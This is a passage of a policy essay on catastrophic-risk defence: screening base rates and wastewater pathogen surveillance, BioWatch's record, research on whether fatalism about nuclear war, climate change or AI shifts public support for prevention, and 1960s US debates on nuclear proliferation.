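A government that expects attempts will want to find the attackers before they act, but attackers are so rare that even an accurate test mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a security agency screens 10 million people, one of whom is planning an attack, with a test that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent. The test will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it never misses an attacker, a person it flags has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the attacker. If clearing each suspect takes 20 hours, the agency needs about 100 investigators for a year.

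The screening is still useful because it has reduced the number of suspects a thousandfold. A second, independent test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people would leave about 100. But each test may also miss the attacker, and if each catches 90 per cent of attackers, both would flag only 81 per cent. Repeating the first test every month, with independent errors each time, would add another 10,000 suspects a month. Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone on Earth would produce about 8 million false alarms at the same error rate.

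Starting with a smaller group helps more. Esvelt wants intelligence agencies to identify extremist groups that would welcome mass death and watch for links between their members and people able to assemble viruses. Applied to his figure of 30,000 skilled scientists, a test with a 0.1 per cent error rate would wrongly flag only about 30. However, many harmless people share some of the beliefs he lists as warning signs, such as the view that humanity is a plague on nature, so a test based on beliefs may have a much higher error rate. A search that starts from extremist groups would also probably have missed Bruce Ivins, the army scientist in the anthrax-letters case.

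Danzig distinguishes a threat, meaning a particular hostile group, from a risk, meaning society's lasting vulnerability to anyone who picks up the same weapon. Police and intelligence work deals well with threats. Danzig cites a RAND Corporation study of 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that ended without splintering into new groups, 40 per cent did so because local police arrested or killed their members. Investigators of those groups had names and associates to follow. A lone scientist with no record gives them far fewer leads, so orders for suspicious DNA are a valuable clue.

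DNA screening also produces false alarms. Esvelt describes the software of the time as notorious for them, and firms had to pay experts to examine each ambiguous order. He helped found SecureDNA, a project that aims to automate the work with a negligible false-alarm rate. Fewer false alarms would make screening cheaper for firms that avoid it because of the cost, and would let the police take the remaining alerts more seriously.

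### Finding the outbreak

If the plotters succeed, the next chance to limit the harm is to notice the disease early. Doctors will quickly notice a disease that kills within days, but they may overlook one that spreads for months or years before people fall ill, as HIV did.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular organisms. In Esvelt's proposal, staff would collect wastewater from airports and arriving aircraft every day, then extract and sequence its DNA and RNA. Software would cut the results into short strings of genetic letters and count how often each string appears. A string whose count keeps doubling probably belongs to something that is spreading, even if no scientist has seen it before. A single site can detect this growth only once the organism is common enough there to produce a clear upward curve. A network of sites can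 also detect the same strings appearing in several cities.

The alternative is a targeted test such as PCR, which copies a known stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Targeted tests are much more sensitive than sequencing, but the people using them must already know what to look for, and an attacker can choose an agent the tests don't target. Esvelt would therefore use sequencing to discover a new agent and targeted tests to track its spread.

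He estimates that sequencing wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. A basic global network at major air hubs might cost as little as tens of millions of dollars, and a fuller system that also monitored rivers and other environments might cost about $2 billion. Most of the cost is sequencing, and he expects its price to keep falling. He thinks the network would catch silent epidemics before too many people were infected, but he doesn't estimate how early it would detect them.

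The amount of warning depends mainly on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose the system raises the alarm once 0.1 per cent of the population has caught the virus, and the number of infections keeps doubling at a steady rate. It takes about 6.6 doublings to go from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

| Time for infections to double | Warning before 10% have caught it | Extra warning from a system ten times as sensitive |
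|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| 10 days | 66 days | 33 days |
| 90 days | 20 months | 10 months |

In the bottom row, there is time to develop and manufacture a vaccine. In the top row, a vaccine ready within 100 days comes far too late, even if the detection system is ten times as sensitive. The warning is still valuable if essential workers can collect respirators from a warehouse the next morning. If the respirators don't exist, officials can do little more than tell people to stay at home.

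Analysts must also interpret an alarm. Infections with an ordinary winter cold keep doubling for weeks too, so analysts would have to rule out familiar causes and decide how unusual a pattern must be before they alert anyone. A strict rule reduces false alarms but leaves less warning time.

### BioWatch

The United States has run a national system to detect biological agents in the air of major cities since 2003, when the Department of Homeland Security launched BioWatch after the anthrax letters. According to Danzig, an efficient release of a kilogram of anthrax could kill tens of thousands of people. Antibiotics work best before victims feel ill, so even a day's warning could save many lives.

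DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a notice inviting grant applications, describes portable units that draw air through filters for 24 hours in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Workers then take the filters to a local laboratory, which uses PCR to test for selected agents. If someone releases anthrax just after a worker has changed the filter, almost a day passes before anyone collects the new filter for testing. The system can't detect an agent that isn't on its list, and it is of little use against a contagious virus that spreads from a few infected travellers.

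By 2014 BioWatch had reported about 150 detections, none of which came from an attack. That is about 12 a year, or one every two or three years for an average city in the programme. Many of the detections came from bacteria that live naturally in the environment, so the laboratories had identified the DNA correctly, but it did not indicate an attack. If the yearly chance of a real attack that the system could detect was 1 per cent, an alarm had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine. A mayor would then be reckless to give antibiotics to a whole city without further evidence, but waiting for that evidence uses up the time that BioWatch was supposed to save.

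Official reviewers doubted that the system worked well enough. In a 2011 report, a National Academies committee called for better testing of BioWatch and closer cooperation with public health agencies, whose doctors and laboratories would have to act on any alarm. DHS was then planning automated sensors that would test the air on the spot, at an estimated lifetime cost of nearly $6 billion. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, urged DHS to reconsider whether it needed them. DHS cancelled the sensors in 2014 but remained committed to the existing system (Defense Daily, *Despite Canceling Next-Generation Bio-Detection System, DHS Examining Upgrades, Advances To BioWatch*). In 2015 the GAO found that DHS still lacked reliable information about what the existing system could detect, and advised against upgrades until it had that information.

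That gap makes it hard to say whether BioWatch, which has cost roughly $80 million a year, is worth the money. DHS's grant notice quotes a 1997 estimate that an attack would cost between $478 million and $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. If early warning halved the loss from an attack that exposed 100,000 people, BioWatch would break even with one such attack every 164 years at the high estimate, or one every three years at the low estimate. Only the first rate is plausible. But nobody has shown that the system would halve the loss, and if it reduced the loss by only 5 per cent, attacks would have to be ten times as frequent for it to break even.

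DHS later tried again to replace BioWatch. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department's under secretary for management halted the new programme until officials had assessed what it could do. The old filters remained in use. In April 2026 DHS offered up to $10 million for three months of field work in 17 of the areas, including Phoenix and Philadelphia.

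Congress used the 2026 spending law to break up the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which ran BioWatch, and move its staff, money and duties elsewhere in DHS, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). AFCEA, a professional association for defence technology, reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would re-create the office inside the federal cybersecurity agency and continue to fund BioWatch.

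### When the money stops

Response capacity has to last until somebody needs it, which may be decades. Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccine capacity wears out at 8 per cent a year, so their $5 billion in yearly spending only keeps the original investment intact. If a government built the factories after a crisis and then stopped maintaining them, half the capacity would be gone in just over eight years. The chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 in that time is only about 8 per cent, so a minister who cut the maintenance budget would probably leave office before anyone noticed the damage.

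After Covid-19 emerged, global production of mRNA vaccine, the type that is easiest to adapt to a new virus, peaked at 580 million doses a month. At that rate it would still take more than a year and a half to give two doses each to 70 per cent of the world's population. As demand fell, firms began to shut down some of the capacity.

American programmes have had similar trouble. HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* covers a letter that senior members of Congress wrote after the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had quietly cut or dismantled several programmes set up after 2001 to detect and prevent terrorism. The newspaper had spoken to more than 30 current and former DHS employees and contractors. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump Budget Proposal Slashes Key Security Preparedness Funds* (2025)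 reports a proposal to end the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program, the main source of federal money for preparing hospitals for emergencies. Congress decides whether such proposals take effect, but a hospital can't easily hire and train staff for a programme that may end next year.

Danzig warns against repeating Vietnam, where, as the saying goes, the United States fought ten one-year wars instead of one ten-year war. He wants long-term investment in research, training and intelligence, and the first of his ten recommendations is a detailed, immediately usable plan for coping with a catastrophic attack in one especially vulnerable city. Such a plan is cheap compared with a sensor network. The sensors are of little use without it, because officials would have to decide after the alarm who will distribute antibiotics, from where and on whose authority.

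Defences are more likely to last if people use them regularly. Glennerster and colleagues assume that reserve factories are rented out between pandemics to make routine vaccines, which recovers 70 per cent of the cost. Regular use would also reveal faults. During Covid-19, one American firm with a contract to provide reserve capacity failed to deliver because its vaccine became contaminated. Esvelt hopes that employers will pay for germicidal lamps themselves, since common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. A warehouse of respirators for essential workers has no regular customers, so it would last only if governments kept paying for it through many years without an attack.

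## Does believing a disaster inevitable change what people support?

Vaccine factories and laboratory controls both need political support that lasts for decades. Telling voters that a disaster is bound to happen might strengthen that support, as Rendall hopes it will in the case of nuclear war, or it might persuade them that prevention is pointless. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the early Cold War, at first by asking people about nuclear weapons and more recently about climate change.

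### Activists and survivalists

The most direct evidence comes from Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, who compared antinuclear activists, survivalists and members of the public in *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983). Survivalists build shelters, store food and water, and plan how their families would evacuate. Fiske (1986) describes their findings in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies.

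| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|
| Can people prevent nuclear war? | Yes | No |
| Can people survive it? | No | Yes |
| How likely is it? | Relatively likely | Relatively likely |
| Who is responsible? | Governments create the risk, and citizens should prevent the war | Historical forces |
| Sense of control over their own lives | Strong | Weak |

Fiske reports the direction of these differences but not their size. Both groups thought nuclear war relatively likely, so their probability estimates can't explain why the survivalists stocked shelters while the other group lobbied politicians. They disagreed about what people could do. The survivalists came close to believing that war would come whatever anyone did, yet they reported little worry about it.

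In Reason's *Don't Plan to Die* (1982), a survivalist describes studying a government handbook on the effects of nuclear weapons and concluding that an informed, prepared family could bring its chance of long-term survival close to 100 per cent. Someone who believes this has a good reason to build a shelter even if arms control has a fair chance of working. The belief that war is survivable may therefore explain why people build shelters better than the belief that it is unpreventable.

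Tyler and McGraw's comparison can't show which belief mattered, or whether either did, because people chose to become activists or survivalists. Their actions may have shaped their beliefs. Campaigners keep hearing from other campaigners that citizens can stop a war, and people who have spent their savings on a shelter want to believe that shelters work. Temperament may also have shaped both their actions and their beliefs. People who feel in control of their lives are probably more likely to join campaigns of any kind, and Fiske reports that antinuclear activists tended to be active on other political issues too.

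We also learn little about how most fatalists behave by comparing committed groups. Suppose that half of 100,000 people think nuclear war cannot be prevented, and that 1 per cent of them build shelters, compared with 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Then 500 of the 550 shelter-builders (91 per cent) will be fatalists. In a survey of shelter-builders, fatalism would look very important, even though 99 per cent of fatalists built no shelter.

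### Most people did neither

Fiske's review covers people outside the two extreme groups that Tyler and McGraw studied. In surveys from the early 1980s, the average respondent put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetime at one third in Pittsburgh and one half in Chicago. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chance of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. In one study, 77 per cent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. But most people never wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

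The few who acted typically thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and had a strong sense of political efficacy, the belief that citizens can influence what governments do. Fiske describes the correlation between efficacy and the intention to act as substantial by the standards of social science. The typical citizen didn't believe that ordinary people could prevent a nuclear war and didn't expect to survive one, and so neither campaigned nor prepared. People who think prevention is hopeless will prepare only if they think preparation works.

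One survey in Fiske's review found a group the researchers called altruistic fatalists. They thought nuclear war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should do good for humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. People who believe nuclear war can't be prevented can therefore respond by stocking a cellar, doing charity work or doing nothing.

Fiske doesn't think the inactive majority were irrational. One citizen's letter hardly changes the chance of war, and most people do little about any political issue beyond voting. This weakens the case that fatalism caused the inaction, since people who thought war was preventable might also have done nothing.

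Worrying about a disaster also differs from expecting it. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, describes a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman that used surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They found that "nuclear anxiety" was two attitudes with different patterns of response. Concern meant frequent worry about the risk of war, while despair meant expecting annihilation. A poll that measured only worry would not distinguish people who want a treaty from people who have given up on treaties.

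Probability estimates are also hard to interpret. Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, surveyed 2,050 Americans in spring 2018 and 1,479 that summer. On average, respondents put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetime at 44 per cent, similar to estimates from the Cold War. With other characteristics held equal, the predicted answer was 50 per cent for an 18-year-old and 33 per cent for an 80-year-old. If the younger person expects to live another 60 years and the older one another nine, these answers imply hazard rates of about 1.2 and 4.4 per cent a year. But the older person probably doesn't believe the yearly risk is nearly four times as high as the younger one does. The most common answer was 50, which may mean "I don't know", as it may have for Lugar's experts.

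### Frightening people

Warnings that a disaster is coming usually frighten people. Dozens of studies measured the effects of one such warning, *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath shown on American television in November 1983. Fiske reports that viewers became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chance of survival. Some felt more worried, and the emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks. People called antinuclear organisations, mostly for information. But study after study found no change in viewers' opinions on arms control or defence spending.

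This is good evidence that a frightening picture of a disaster doesn't by itself change policy preferences. It is weak evidence about the belief in inevitability, because the film didn't change viewers' estimates of the likelihood of war. Their sense of political efficacy also stayed the same. The film did change their view of whether they could survive, which is the other belief that separated activists from survivalists. Their policy views stayed the same despite this change, which suggests that survivability matters less to those views than Tyler and McGraw's comparison might imply.

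The studies could also have missed an effect for two reasons. First, support for a mutual freeze was already so high that it had little room to rise. Second, publicity about the film reached people who never watched it. Both viewers and non-viewers reported thinking more about nuclear war afterwards, so comparing them would understate the combined influence of the film and its publicity.

Fear can also push people in opposite directions. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut study from the 1980s, included an experiment in which arousing fear increased antinuclear activism among women but decreased it among men. In a statistical model based on the same data, denial and a sense of power over political events directly affected people's intentions to act. Lytle and Karl cite later research on health and safety warnings, which found that people react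 most defensively when a warning combines a strong threat with little advice on how to reduce it. This finding favours Rendall's version of the message, "War is inevitable unless governments do the following", over "War is inevitable", because Rendall's includes advice, but none of these studies compared the two.

An argument may change people's beliefs without changing which policies they prefer. In *Causal beliefs about nuclear deterrence drive nuclear attitudes but not policy preferences*, Vranka, Rosendorf and Smetana report an experiment with 814 American adults. One group read arguments against the idea that nuclear weapons prevent wars, for example that India and Pakistan fought in 1999 although both had them. The other group read about international trade. The arguments weakened belief in deterrence and made attitudes toward nuclear weapons less favorable among both Republicans and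 Democrats, but they didn't significantly shift preferences between deterrence and disarmament.

### Fatalism about the climate

Research on climate change has measured more directly whether people think prevention is possible. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. They defined climate fatalism as the belief that climate change is unstoppable, together with a feeling that one can do nothing about it. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Both were less likely among fatalists, and fatalism also affected how people responded to the danger they perceived. Mayer and Smith advise politicians to describe the problem as difficult but solvable.

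The sample is far larger than any in the nuclear studies, but the study has the same weakness. Mayer and Smith measured beliefs and willingness to pay at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Someone who doesn't want to pay higher fuel taxes may find it comforting to decide that the taxes would be useless.

"Unstoppable" is ambiguous in the same way as "inevitable". One respondent may mean that some further warming is now unavoidable, which is compatible with supporting deep cuts in emissions. Another may mean that cuts would make no difference, and refusing to pay for them is consistent with that belief. The survey result would be much more informative if it showed whether people who think cuts are useless support flood defences or lose interest in climate policy altogether.

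### Does preparing for a disaster weaken support for preventing it?

Economists argue that insurance can weaken prevention, and some climate researchers have feared that the public would react to adaptation in a similar way. Adaptation (living with a changed climate, for example by building sea walls) corresponds roughly to resilience, and mitigation (reducing emissions) to prevention. If voters hear that sea walls will protect them, they may care less about emissions. But hearing about sea walls may instead remind them that the sea is rising and make them more eager to cut emissions.

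Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested these predictions with a news article about an irrigation technology. One version said the technology improved efficiency, another said it reduced emissions, and the adaptation version said it made farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the adaptation version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment, about reducing the need for air conditioning in public buildings, didn't reproduce this result. Carrico and colleagues found no evidence in either experiment that discussing adaptation lowers support for mitigation.

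The apparent increase among moderates could easily be chance, since it appeared in only one political group and did not recur in the second experiment. The finding that support did not decrease is more believable because other studies are consistent with it. Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh note in *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation* that earlier research had found increased support for mitigation after people thought about adaptation. In one of those earlier experiments, participants who had first answered questions about adaptation were more willing to take steps such as flying less. In *Hand in Hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) surveyed two European samples, of 616 and 309 people, and found that those who endorsed adaptation also tended to endorse mitigation.

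People may respond differently to information about the costs of preparing than to information about its benefits. Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) point out in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* that discussing adaptation may make climate change look manageable, while learning what adaptation costs may alert people to how much is at stake. A voter who hears that a sea wall will cost billions may decide that cutting emissions is better value.

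*Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two preregistered experiments on American adults, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data, which kept them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. People's preference for adaptation over mitigation depended on their political party and on how the researchers described adaptation. An average across the whole population could therefore hide opposite reactions in different groups.

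### From climate change to deliberate attack

Climate change differs from misuse in ways that limit how far these results apply. It is already happening, and every reduction in emissions avoids a little harm, whereas a control on dangerous viruses may succeed completely against one attacker and fail completely against the next. Climate mitigation also requires ordinary people to pay more or travel less. Most voters would never notice that a firm had started screening DNA orders, so those who are fatalistic about misuse have less to refuse.

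An attack also has a perpetrator, and people want to stop and punish an attacker even if they expect another one later. Rendall gives the example of a city where murder is practically certain to continue. Hardly anyone there would conclude that the police should stop arresting murderers. I therefore expect fatalism to reduce support for restriction less than it reduces willingness to pay for climate policy, but I know of no direct test.

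The findings on adaptation probably transfer better. Hospital drills for a chemical attack would remind people that such an attack is possible, much as sea walls remind them of rising water. A safety campaign that promised complete protection might still make them complacent. Support for mitigation didn't fall in the experiments described above, but none of them offered people complete protection, so they don't rule this out.

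### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have varied how inevitable AI misuse or AI development seems to people and then measured their support for regulation. Researchers have run several kinds of similar studies, with mixed results.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to different messages about the pace of AI development. The forecasts for "transformative AI" ranged from 2026 to 2060 (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*). Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but didn't meaningfully change when they expected the losses to happen, or their support for retraining programmes and a universal basic income.

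This null result concerns timing, so it doesn't show that inevitability is irrelevant. A person can be sure AI will arrive in 2060, or think it might arrive next year unless governments stop it. Retraining and a basic income also soften the effects of job losses without preventing them, so the result is evidence about support for resilience, not restriction. And people may have disbelieved the forecasts. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, when AI systems were much less capable than they are now.

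*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which reading a positive message about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidizing its adoption. Because the message changed how beneficial AI seemed, the result may not apply to beliefs about whether anyone can stop it.

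Large studies have also not tested whether believing a disaster inevitable changes what people support. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions about AI and about policies to prevent harm from it, while a control group read nothing. All the messages were about what AI is and bias in AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but they studied AI's economic effects and why AI hasn't become a polarising political issue.

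A suitable experiment would separately vary two beliefs that occurred together in Tyler and McGraw's activists and survivalists. Some participants would read that governments can prevent most attacks, and others that they can't. Within each group, half would read that good preparation limits the damage, and half that it makes little difference. All participants would then say how much they support restriction and how much they support response capacity. For the restriction questions, researchers could adapt those in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used three statements to measure support for slowing AI development and another three to measure support for banning advanced AI.

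A study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. With 250 in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that received ethical approval from Cornell University in June 2026, plans to assign 250 people to each main message. Its public registration doesn't identify the messages. If one of them concerns inevitability, a null result would rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

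### Public opinion and official decisions

Even if a message changed public opinion, officials might not follow. In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), people in seven countries chose between regulatory options whose features varied at random. They strongly supported regulating AI, and generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred public rules to self-regulation by companies. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that registered American voters, 1,741 of whom were surveyed in February 2026, favoured rules even at the risk of losing the country's lead in AI. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have instead argued that regulation could give that lead away.

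The results of such polls depend on their wording. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI oversight, asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent. A majority supported oversight every time, but the 19-point gap is larger than most of the effects researchers look for in framing experiments.

Majority support for a policy may achieve little. The United States never adopted a nuclear freeze, despite the broad support that Fiske describes. People can agree with a policy in a survey without doing anything to advance it, and an official who ignores a large but inactive majority may lose few votes. Fiske also cites analysts who think that public opinion rarely influences foreign policy. If they are right, officials' own beliefs about inevitability matter far more than the public's.

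There is much less evidence about officials. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. It argues that this belief directly affected how senators saw their role. Its main example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

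Blumenthal may also have been making a political forecast: he may have thought a pause was technically possible but expected Congress, the companies or China to refuse. A senator who opposes a pause for other reasons also has an incentive to call it unrealistic, because then he doesn't have to argue that it would be a bad idea. Public testimony isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. Private memoranda, in which officials explain their choices to each other, are better evidence, and governments have released many of them about the spread of nuclear weapons.

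## How did expectations of nuclear spread shape policy in the 1960s?

American officials disagreed in the early 1960s about whether anyone could stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The government has since released many of the secret memoranda, intelligence estimates and committee minutes that record their arguments. These papers show how officials based policy on their beliefs about a dangerous technology.

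The papers deal with which states would acquire the bomb, a step that comes before misuse. A state with nuclear weapons may never use them, and no state has used them in war since 1945. People who call misuse inevitable combine three claims, and this case is evidence about the first, that the capability will spread.

### Kennedy's forecast

President Kennedy (1963) gave the best-known forecast in *The President's News Conference*, when a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. He was predicting what would happen if governments failed. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union partly succeeded, agreeing to stop all nuclear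 tests except those underground.

Kennedy's forecast implied about one new nuclear power a year, but the actual rate has been about one a decade. There were six nuclear powers by 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and seven by 1975, after India tested a device in 1974. Today there are nine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts five new nuclear states in the four decades after China's first test in 1964, including South Africa, which later gave up its weapons.

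American intelligence agencies expected far less nuclear spread than Kennedy did. They had studied the question systematically since 1957, when they came under pressure to look at the "fourth country" problem (National Security Archive, 2005). In *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) quotes a CIA letter of October 1962 complaining that government reports had exaggerated how soon and how far the weapons would spread.

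Three months after Kennedy's warning, analysts from several agencies judged in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) that eight countries, besides the four existing nuclear powers, could afford to develop usable nuclear weapons within ten years.

| Country | Time from decision to first test | Analysts' expectation in 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
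| China | Decision already taken | Test in 1964 or later | Tested in October 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Would try unless outsiders deterred it | Had the capability by the late 1960s |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Uncertain | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Probably would not start | Tested in 1974 |
| Canada | 1–2 years | Unlikely | No weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Would keep to peaceful projects for some years | No weapons |
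| Italy | 5–6 years | Highly unlikely | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Unlikely | No weapons |

If all eight had built weapons, there would have been 12 nuclear powers by 1973. For the number to reach Kennedy's 15 or 20, other countries would have had to develop the means much faster than the analysts expected, or get weapons or a great deal of help from abroad. But the analysts also warned that peaceful reactor programmes were bringing many countries close to a bomb, so the number of nuclear powers could rise quickly if whatever was holding them back failed.

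### When Washington shared

Before 1964, American governments often helped their allies towards nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower wanted the European allies to have their own, partly so that American troops could eventually go home. In 1957 he refused to threaten France with a loss of military aid over its bomb programme, because this would "sacrifice everything that we had built up in NATO". A 1958 law allowed the president to help a country's weapons programme once it had made substantial progress. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter observed that this gave other allies a reason to start their own programmes.

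Eisenhower also proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet carrying nuclear missiles that NATO members would control jointly. He hoped Europeans would eventually run it without an American veto. Kennedy kept the plan but insisted on the veto, and saw the fleet mainly as a way to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. He also ordered locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody could fire them without Washington's authority.

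Yet Kennedy didn't oppose every new arsenal, despite his fear of 20 nuclear powers. Months before his news conference, he offered missiles to Britain and France. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow to avoid any clause that would stop him from giving weapons to France. Some of his officials went further. In 1961 the head of policy planning at the State Department suggested helping India build a bomb before China did.

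Miller explains this by arguing that opposing all new arsenals appeals only to officials who expect one bomb to lead to others, which Miller calls a nuclear domino effect. An enemy's bomb is always bad for Washington, but an ally's bomb has mixed effects because it helps deter a common enemy, and trying to stop it may damage the alliance. Suppose an ally's bomb benefits Washington by 5 units and an enemy's bomb harms it by 20. If the ally's bomb raises the chance of an enemy's bomb by 10 percentage points, the expected harm is 2, so Washington gains by tolerating the ally's bomb. If it raises the chance by 50 points, the expected harm is 10, and Washington loses by tolerating it.

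In the 1950s and early 1960s, intelligence analysts thought that one country's nuclear weapons would do little to make others seek them. A September 1960 estimate, written after France's first test, judged that West Germany, Sweden, Japan and India were unlikely to start weapons programmes in the next several years. Miller adds that Kennedy didn't think British and French weapons would inevitably lead to German ones. This is plausible, but it is in some tension with Kennedy's public warning, which makes sense only if he thought many other countries would follow.

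### The Gilpatric Committee

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The test was more alarming than the French one because China was poor, so other poor countries might conclude that they could build a bomb too. China was also the first nuclear power in Asia, and its neighbours now had new reasons to want nuclear weapons, for security and prestige.

Officials were already divided over how to respond to nuclear spread. In June 1964 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked whether anyone had seriously considered giving nuclear weapons to India if China got them. In August the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that there could soon be ten nuclear powers and then possibly twenty. Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, distrusted both general arms control and occasional pressure on single countries. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*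 (1964), he advised finding out why each government wanted a bomb and addressing those reasons directly.

President Johnson gave the question to a committee of ten outsiders led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. At its first meeting, on 1 December 1964, Gilpatric reported that people in the government were asking "whether nuclear proliferation may not be inevitable and in some cases even desirable". The committee considered four policies:

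1. Allow some countries to acquire weapons, because nobody could stop them or because the United States would benefit.
2. Continue to oppose new arsenals when doing so was fairly cheap.
3. Accept substantial costs and risks to prevent new arsenals.
4. Make prevention the highest aim of foreign policy, and try to reverse some existing nuclear programmes as well.

Rusk favoured giving allies access to American weapons so that they wouldn't build their own. He suggested a stockpile from which Asian allies could draw in a crisis, and in November he said he could conceive of situations in which it might be desirable for India or Japan to have their own weapons. In January he told the committee that non-proliferation was "not the overriding element in US relations with the rest of the world". His deputy George Ball warned against making the Germans second-class citizens. John McCloy, a member of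 the committee, thought that giving up the MLF might be at least as dangerous as the spread of nuclear weapons.

Gilpatric replied that Washington couldn't treat countries case by case when each decision affected so many others. An Indian bomb might lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian, then an Israeli. A State Department paper, written a week after the first meeting, argued that the spread wasn't yet inevitable but soon would be unless the government acted. It added that "even a small chance of halting proliferation may be worth a dozen MLFs". The secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, had supported a shared nuclear force for Asia in December, but by 7 January he had decided that nobody could control selective spread. According to the historian Hal Brands, whom Miller cites, McNamara's briefing that day settled the matter for the committee.

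The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, as it was formally called, chose the third policy in its report of 21 January 1965. All ten members signed, including McCloy. They wrote that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return", and that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off a chain reaction. They believed a major American effort could halt or slow the spread but admitted it might fail. They recommended it anyway, because "even partial success would be worth the costs we can expect to incur". A reader could doubt that prevention would work and still accept the argument, because it depended only on some chance of success and a very large benefit.

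The committee also considered how well the United States could live with more nuclear powers. Its members thought that defences might substantially reduce the danger from small arsenals, but that millions of American lives would always be at risk. They asked the Pentagon to consider such defences but concentrated on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They wanted a treaty against it, a ban on all nuclear tests, nuclear-free regions, and inspection of civilian reactors. They also proposed to make the bomb less attractive to particular countries. India, for example, would get help with prestigious scientific projects, support for a larger role at the United Nations and perhaps a promise of protection from nuclear attack, but might lose aid if it built a bomb.

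The committee's members agreed more on the aim than on the means. Several still thought something like the MLF was essential to keep West Germany from building its own weapons. Some preferred closer consultation with the Germans, and others wanted more emphasis on German reunification. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965) notes that the committee left open whether a treaty should allow such shared forces, a question that was the main obstacle to agreement with the Soviet Union.

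### From the report to the treaty

Johnson didn't adopt the report at once. In a memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that Rusk had "real doubts" and that there would be no public discussion of the report for the time being. The committee had drafted a presidential order to carry out its recommendations, but Johnson never issued it.

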